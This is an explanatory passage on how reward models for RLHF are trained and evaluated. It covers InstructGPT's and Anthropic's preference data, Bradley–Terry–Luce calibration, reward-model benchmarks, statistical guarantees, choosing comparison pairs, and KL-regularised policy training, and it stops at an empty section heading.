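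For the reward model, a contractor ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, and contractors read far less than if they had compared each pair separately.

Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, however. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model encountered the same response up to eight times in a single pass, and it overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch, the group of examples behind one update of the parameters. The network then processes each response once and uses its score in all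 eight comparisons. This was much cheaper, and it improved accuracy on new pairs. The loss for each prompt is the average over its pairs,

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y^+,\, y^-)} \log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-) \big),$$

so a ranking of nine does not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

The InstructGPT models had up to 175 billion parameters, but all of them were trained against a reward model with 6 billion. A smaller reward model saved computation, and training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers added a constant to the reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. This fixes one free constant for the whole reward model but leaves the separate constant for each prompt undetermined.

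The researchers also used the reward model outside reinforcement learning, to pick the final version of the language model fine-tuned on demonstrations. After one pass through the demonstrations, this model was already getting worse at predicting unseen ones, but its reward scores and human ratings kept improving, so the researchers continued for 16 passes.

#### How accurate the reward model was

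The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%. To test whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the fifth group.

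The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on these comparisons is below 100%, because annotators disagree with one another. Suppose that two annotators picked at random agree on 72.6% of pairs. A predictor that always picked the majority's choice would then match a single annotator's choice 73–84% of the time. It would be 73% if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair were equally contentious. An accuracy of 72.4% is therefore somewhere between almost the best possible and about 11 points below it.

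Contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

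The judges had also supplied the training data, which might have biased their choices, but contractors who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often. The results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The 85% figure reflects the whole training procedure, including the demonstrations, which alone had already brought a large improvement over GPT-3.

### Choices made in live conversation

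In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected choices at Anthropic from crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, read two possible replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four choices.

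Workers did one of two tasks. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or help with a piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, which then counted as the worse one in training. As a result, helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, and harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to regret this design because it gave them many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a harmful request well. They recommended that others let workers choose the better reply in both tasks.

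OpenAI had trained and supervised its contractors closely, while Anthropic selected workers by the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Workers also indicated how strong each preference was, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

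The data came in three parts:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness choices | Harmlessness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before any training on choices | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated weekly | 22,000 | none |

For the third part, the researchers retrained the reward model and the language model roughly once a week for about five weeks, and gave each new version to the crowdworkers. They had found that their reward models were less accurate when both replies had high scores. Differences between good replies are subtler, and the early data contained few good replies. Weekly collection supplied more of them, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The pool of workers also changed during the project, but a controlled experiment with the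 same amount of data supported the result.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. A single reward model trained on both kinds of data could handle both, and larger models did so more reliably. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the amount of data or the size of the model grew by a fixed factor.

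#### Do the predicted probabilities come true?

A reward model is accurate on a pair of responses if it scores the preferred one higher, by any margin. The BTL model also uses the gap between the two scores to predict how often people will prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model is calibrated if these predictions match how often people actually prefer it.

Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by reward gap, $\Delta$, and compared how often the higher-scoring reply won in each group with $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The reward model trained only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. The one trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident, as the higher-scoring reply won a little more often than predicted. Within the range they tested, a reward gap could therefore be read as a probability of being preferred, which gives reinforcement learning a meaningful scale.

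Good calibration doesn't prove that the BTL model is right, because calibration compares predictions with choices averaged over many pairs. Suppose annotators tend to prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, all equally strongly. The fitted model then predicts an even choice for every pair. If the two responses in each pair are shown in random order, the first wins half the time on average across the three pairs, so the model appears perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about every pair.

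Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar text. The researchers tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons, some with responses written by people. The models picked the better response in 86% of cases, but made a few very confident mistakes. In the worst, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The better response admitted not knowing, while the other was a fluent explanation with false numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the false explanation much higher, possibly because they were trained only on text written by language models and this was a carefully constructed human falsehood.

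### Reward models since 2025

The loss has hardly changed. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) uses the same formula, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained with it as one of the two dominant kinds. The other kind is language models that write out a judgement.

The datasets used to train reward models have grown a great deal. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million that passed their checks. People verified a small part of the data under a strict protocol that, for example, required them to look up factual claims. Language models guided by these labels checked much of the rest.

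Their experiments suggest that label quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on the small initial dataset. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. How people checked the labels also made a large difference. Their corrections raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines, other tools and detailed guidelines.

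Two Skywork models show how much the field has changed. Both started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and learned from pairwise choices. The older one had 80,000 pairs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Older model (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choosing between two responses in chat, safety and reasoning | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Finding the best of four responses | 71.8 | 84.1 |
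| PPE Preference | Predicting people's choices | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Recognising verifiably correct answers | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Noticing small errors regardless of style | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Judging hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 62.9 | 80.0 |

The two models are about three points apart on RewardBench, long the standard test, but the newer model leads by 12 to 28 points on the other tests. RewardBench had become too easy to distinguish between good reward models, and parts of it had leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from its earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found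 that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% it would score on pairs. One part adds constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". Another part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the differences among the right ones. RewardBench 2 is therefore one of the few tests that measure the size of the gaps between scores.

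The newer Skywork model scored 98% on recognising responses that stay on topic but only 66% on precise constraints. Stanford AIMS Lab's online database *Reward Modeling* lists results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and does not classify the benchmark as saturated. Separate benchmarks exist for specialised uses such as web agents, images and legal questions (*LegalRewardBench*, 2026).

Skywork's models have remained hard to beat. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported an average score of 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench for a system built on a general language model with 27 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 85.6.

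### What held-out accuracy measures

Most of these benchmarks report accuracy on held-out pairs, which the developers did not use in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score, counting ties as half.

The meaning of the score depends on how the better response was chosen. If annotators chose it, their disagreement limits the best possible score, as with InstructGPT. This may partly explain why the newer Skywork model reaches only 77% on people's choices. If a program or a known answer determined the choice, 100% is possible, but the benchmark then measures whether a reward model recognises correct answers, which aren't always the ones people prefer.

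Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far apart the two responses' scores are. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a predicted probability of 0.69 to 0.9997.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces several responses and the reward model picks one, so only the order of the reward model's scores matters. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and the quality of the chosen responses. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 50 to 69 gave similar results, and some with top scores did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts all ranking errors equally,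 although some do little harm in training and others a lot. Measures that account for this difference usually predicted the results of training better than accuracy did, but sometimes still poorly.

Another use of a reward model is to filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from many prompts. Here the free constant for each prompt matters, because adding a number to all the scores for one prompt can move its responses into or out of the selection without changing accuracy. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a dataset in which people had rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

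They then subtracted the average score of some other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. This kept the order within every prompt the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a Skywork model trained only on pairwise choices. Its scores evidently contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, even though the loss does not encourage this.

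Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on ratings, some with information about each prompt's average rating and some without. At the larger of two sizes, the models without this information ordered 76.1% of pairs within a prompt correctly, compared with 75.3% for the models with it. But the responses that the models without it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

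## How can a reward model score responses that nobody has compared?

Statisticians developed the BTL model for players or products that are compared many times. Chatbot arenas, public websites that rank language models, still use it this way. People compare two language models' responses to the same prompt, and each language model counts as one player with one score. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

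In reward modelling the players are the responses, and annotators usually see each response once, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores requires a number of random comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$, roughly the number needed to sort $N$ items by comparing them two at a time. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 630 comparisons for 130 language models and 1.15 million for 100,000 responses. The arena has thousands of times more than 630 comparisons, while 100,000 responses would yield only 50,000.

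Fitting a separate score for each response would be of little use. If response A beats B once and neither appears in another comparison, we learn nothing about how A compares with any other response, and a new response would have no score.

### Scores from features

Sports analysts have a similar problem when they want to rate a team before its first match. They can estimate its strength from what they know about it, such as its players or its funding. As Sun and colleagues recount, Springall brought this idea into the BTL model in 1973 by making each score a weighted sum of features:

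$$r(x, y) = w_1 \phi_1(x, y) + w_2 \phi_2(x, y) + \dots + w_d \phi_d(x, y).$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a number that describes the prompt and response, and we fit the model by estimating $d$ weights instead of one score per response. Freezing all but the last layer of a reward model gives the same logistic regression on differences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats Springall's regression, rather than Bradley and Terry's original model, as the foundation of reward modelling.

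Suppose annotators compare response A with B, and C with D, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other. Two features describe each response:

| Response | Factual errors | Examples | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.10 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1.50 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −2.20 |

Annotators prefer A to B three times in four. A has one fewer error, so an error lowers the score by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. They prefer C to D two times in three, and C has one more example, so an example raises the score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. These weights put A ahead of C by 1.50, so annotators should prefer A to C 82% of the time. If we gave each response a separate score instead, we could raise C and D by any equal amount without affecting the fit, so the comparisons would not determine whether A or C scores higher. The weights also give a new response with one error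 and one example a score of −0.41. This assumes that an error lowers the score by the same amount in every response, which these two comparisons cannot test.

Now suppose that A and B are in prose, while C and D are bulleted lists. A third feature, equal to 1 for lists and 0 for prose, is the same for both responses in each pair, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. More comparisons within the two pairs therefore cannot determine its weight or the odds between A and C, but comparisons between prose and lists would help.

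Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons the linear model needs. They assume that the BTL model holds and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $w^*$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( (\hat w - w^*) \cdot (\phi_i^{(1)} - \phi_i^{(2)}) \big)^2} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

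where $\phi_i^{(1)}$ and $\phi_i^{(2)}$ are the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The left side is the typical error in the fitted reward gaps, taken over the $n$ pairs in the data. It depends on the number of features but not on the number of different responses, and four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The constant $C$ is larger when the true gaps can be very large. The bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data, so it is silent about prose against lists in the example.

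### A guarantee for neural networks

Sun and colleagues extend this kind of result to scores that are not weighted sums. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and a smaller neural network turns the embedding into a score. They prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones on average for pairs like those in the data. The differences in reward between responses then approach the true differences for most such pairs.

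In symbols, let $p_0$ be the true probabilities of the two possible choices and $\hat p$ the predicted ones. The measure of error is the average of $\log(p_0/\hat p)$, weighted by the true probabilities and capped at a constant $B$ so that a single terrible prediction cannot make it infinite. Sun and colleagues show that

$$R_B(p_0, \hat p) \;\le\; C' B L\, \phi_n \log^2 n, \qquad \phi_n \propto n^{-m/(m+d)},$$

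where $L$ is the number of layers in the network and $C'$ is a constant. The number $m$ is larger when the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and when near-certain choices are rare.

The proof assumes that the BTL model is true, that the embedding contains everything that matters to the reward, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. It also requires a sparse network whose size grows with the data at a particular rate.

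The bound shows that the scores converge, but not how many comparisons a real reward model needs. If $m = 4$ and the embedding has four numbers, four times as much data halves $\phi_n$. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists an embedding size of 4,096 for a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that size, halving $\phi_n$ would take about $2^{1025}$ times as much data. Reward models work after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, so the differences that matter probably lie in far fewer dimensions. Zhu and colleagues also expect the features of meaningful text to occupy only a small part of the space.

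The same analysis shows why pairs in which one response is almost certain to be preferred are poor evidence about the size of the reward gap. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability changes the estimated gap by 0.04 when the choice is nearly even, but by about 1 when the probability is near 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses fairly close in reward.

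### When only the order matters

Picking the best of several responses only requires ranking them correctly, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. They argue that using the BTL model makes the problem harder than necessary, because the model must also predict how often people will prefer each response.

A model that agrees closely enough with annotators will provably also mostly agree with the true reward, provided annotators are usually right. However, the overall bound guarantees the right order on at least half of all pairs only if the model matches more than 98% of the annotators' choices. InstructGPT's reward model matched about 72%, so support for using this approach with human data comes from experiments.

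An ordinary classifier is an alternative to the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Each comparison becomes two separate examples, with the preferred response labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost". The classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and its predicted log odds of "won" serve as that response's score. Because each example contains only one response, developers can use standard tools such as decision trees.

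The classifier estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent. If each of the three responses from the earlier example, with strengths 6, 2 and 1, is compared with the other two equally often, they win 80%, 46% and 24% of their comparisons, which gives scores of 1.41, −0.17 and −1.16. The order is the same as under the BTL model, but the gaps are 1.58 and 1.00 instead of 1.10 and 0.69. The scores also depend on the opponents, so a good response that is compared only with better ones will get a low score unless the classifier has seen similar responses win elsewhere.

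Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and Anthropic's prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of a human annotator, with random errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. To test each new reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 responses and checked that pick against the existing model's scores.

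With 40,000 comparisons, the BTL model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the classifier's performance fell less and it overtook the BTL model. At a fixed, moderate level of noise, the classifier also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated errors followed the BTL formula exactly, so the classifier's advantage must come from how it learns from limited, noisy data, not from a more realistic account of choice. Picking the best of 500 responses tests only how the classifier ranks them, so the results do not show how its scores would work in reinforcement learning.

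The experiments also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which the regression allows. One language model's responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes labels unreliable. Sun and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions that mixing prompts raises the share of correct labels, and it also produced better reward models in the experiments. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten, where the reward model often learned nothing useful from same-prompt comparisons. It was smaller when they were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly chosen pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle pairs, so the problem is probably common.

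However, the simulated annotator already had a single scale for all prompts. A person choosing between a good explanation of the sky and a good poem may not have one, and these experiments did not test people on such choices.

### How gaps and connections affect learning

Two properties of the data largely determine how many comparisons a reward model needs, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). One is the margin, which is the size of the true reward gap between two responses. If the model's estimate of the gap is off by less than the gap itself, the model still ranks the two responses correctly, so a rough estimate is enough when the gap is wide.

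The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons pin down differences between the responses that the reward model will later have to score. Take two candidate reward functions, $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the gaps they give to a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y}\big(f(x,y) - g(x,y)\big)\big]},$$

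where the bottom line averages over the test prompts and responses. The formula looks for the worst case, two functions that differ a lot on the test responses but hardly at all on the training pairs. In the example with prose and lists, two functions can agree on every training pair and still give lists completely different scores, so $\lambda = 0$. With a separate score for each response, $\lambda$ is zero whenever the comparisons split the responses into unconnected groups, as in Zermelo's divided tournaments.

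When the reward model can represent the true reward, these two properties combine into a bound on the share of test pairs in the right order. With high probability, for every threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true gap, $D$ is a constant, and Comp increases with the flexibility of the reward model and decreases as comparisons accumulate. Poor connectivity can cancel the benefit of a large dataset.

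Pukdee and colleagues tested this on real data by training four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They froze the language model and fitted only the last layer. They tested all four models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using a Skywork reward model's scores to determine the right answers.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
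|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's choices) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two safety-focused datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity to UltraFeedback's general instructions. UltraFeedback had large margins and good connectivity and did best, although it also had the advantage of matching the test data. The two measures do not fully explain accuracy, since HH-RLHF exceeded PKU-SafeRLHF on both but was slightly less accurate.

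### Choosing which pairs to show

Usually, developers sample several responses to a prompt and pick two at random for an annotator, as *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) notes. They could get more from the same number of labels by choosing pairs deliberately. For a linear reward model, statisticians measure what a comparison can teach by its Fisher information,

$$I = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,(\phi^{(1)} - \phi^{(2)})(\phi^{(1)} - \phi^{(2)})^\top.$$

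The first part is largest when the choice is even. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so one even pair is worth more than five pairs with a gap of 3 and the same difference in features. The rest is a matrix that records which features differ and by how much. The best pairs therefore differ a lot in their features but are still close to an even choice.

A common shortcut is to pick the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, but these can include nearly identical responses, and comparing those provides almost no information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead uses D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the summed information matrices. In the example with lists, the determinant stays at zero until someone compares prose with a list, so this method would choose that comparison first. The calculation needs an estimate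 of the reward, which is least reliable at the start.

InstructGPT's researchers split each ranking of responses into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this method converges to the right weights if the Plackett–Luce model holds, but that fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise estimates in large samples.

#### Pairing the best of several responses with another

Many datasets use a different rule. Developers generate $N$ responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either a random one of the others or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, the judge makes no mistakes and the losing response is a fresh sample from the language model. The BTL fit then gives

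$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best of } N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$ and $P_{\text{best of } N}$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ samples. If no single response is very common, this is close to $(N-1)\ln F(y)$ plus a constant, where $F(y)$ is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than $y$.

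These scores put responses in the right order, but their gaps depend on $N$. The gap between a response better than 90% of what the language model writes and one better than 50% is 0.59 when $N = 2$ and 8.8 when $N = 16$. Developers who read these gaps as preference probabilities would get 64% and over 99.9%. In the versions that developers use, both responses come from the same set of $N$ and the best one always wins, so no finite scores fit exactly. If the reward model's scores have a fixed limit and the losing response is picked at random, the result approaches the simple version as $N$ grows. If the losing response is instead the worst of the $N$, the result approaches a different formula, in which the probability that $y$ is the worst of $N$ samples replaces $P_{\text{base}}$.

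A larger $N$ widens the margins but weakens connectivity, because almost every comparison involves a response near the top and few pair two middling responses. In a simulation, large $N$ worked best when there were few comparisons. From about 8,000 comparisons, $N = 2$ did at least as well, and at 131,000 it beat $N = 8$ by up to ten percentage points.

With real prompts and a Skywork reward model as the judge, large $N$ again helped when pairs were scarce. With more pairs, small $N$ matched it but never did better. For example, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The larger dataset needed four times as many labelled pairs but half as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are expensive and a small one when generating text is the main cost.

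Accuracy also depends on which responses are available for selection. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. Comparing excellent answers with very good ones teaches a reward model little about separating harmful answers from acceptable ones.

### Coverage of the responses that training will produce

A reward model that is accurate on test responses like those in its data can still be wrong about the different responses a policy later produces. Zhu and colleagues describe a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. More generally, a rarely compared response can get a high score by chance, and a policy that maximizes the score will then choose that response.

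Their remedy is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ produces, $v$ the features of a typical response in the data, and $\Sigma$ the average of the matrices $(\phi^{(1)} - \phi^{(2)})(\phi^{(1)} - \phi^{(2)})^\top$ over all comparisons. Instead of the estimated reward alone, the policy maximises

$$\hat w \cdot (\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; c\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda_0 I)^{-1} (\bar\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

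The second term penalizes a policy for differing from $v$ in ways that the comparisons rarely tested. The constant $c$ shrinks as data accumulate, and the small number $\lambda_0$ keeps the inverse finite. If $v$ represents prose and nobody has compared prose with lists, a policy that writes lists receives a large penalty, whatever score the lists get.

With this penalty, the loss of true reward in the four-response case shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general, the data need not cover every possible response, as long as they cover the differences between $v$ and the responses of the best policy, or of any other policy the developer would be satisfied to match.

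Developers cannot compute this penalty exactly when the whole reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising the policy for departing from the original language model, as InstructGPT's training did, serves a similar purpose because it keeps the policy close to text that the comparisons cover.

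## What happens when a language model is trained to raise its reward?

Developers base this penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. For one prompt, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability. It grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Developers then look for the policy that maximises

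$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that stood for an annotator's ability earlier.

### The ideal policy

If we could set the probability of every response directly, the best policy would have a simple formula. Multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

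$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt, the reference probabilities cancel:

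$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores of 0, 1 and 2:

| Score | Reference probability | Weight at β = 1 | Ideal probability at β = 1 | Ideal probability at β = 0.5 |
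|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The average score rises from 0.7 under the reference model to 1.35 at $\beta = 1$, where the KL divergence is 0.32, and to 1.76 at $\beta = 0.5$, where the KL divergence is 0.92.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every weight and their total by the same number, so the ideal policy stays the same. Scaling the scores does change the policy, because doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The ideal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. For the two explanations of why the sky is blue, with a gap of 1.7, the factor is 5.5 at $\beta = 1$ and about 24 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

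This also makes training favor the better response more strongly on prompts that are easier to judge, even when the improvement is worth the same. In an earlier example, two prompts had the same true gap of 1, but the fitted gap was 2 on the prompt that was easier to judge and 0.5 on the harder one. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 on the easy prompt and by 1.6 on the hard one.

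### How developers train the policy

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore approach the ideal policy by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy.

The update follows a policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

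where the advantage $A(x, y)$ is the response's score minus the policy's average score on that prompt. If the two sky explanations score 1.3 and −0.4 and the average is 0.45, their advantages are 0.85 and −0.85. To include the KL penalty, developers subtract $\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from each score first.

InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several small steps with each batch of responses. PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the batch. Once this ratio has moved by a set amount, often 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours, PPO clips the objective so that moving the ratio further doesn't increase it. Clipping limits the change from each batch, in addition to the KL penalty's limit on the total distance from the reference model. PPO also trains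 a second network to predict the average score. Newer methods such as RLOO and GRPO do without this network by drawing several responses to each prompt and comparing their scores.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, is simpler because it doesn't change the language model's parameters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that sampling this way multiplies a response's probability by $n\,U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. With 16 draws, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. The conventional formula for the KL divergence from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

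### Over-optimisation

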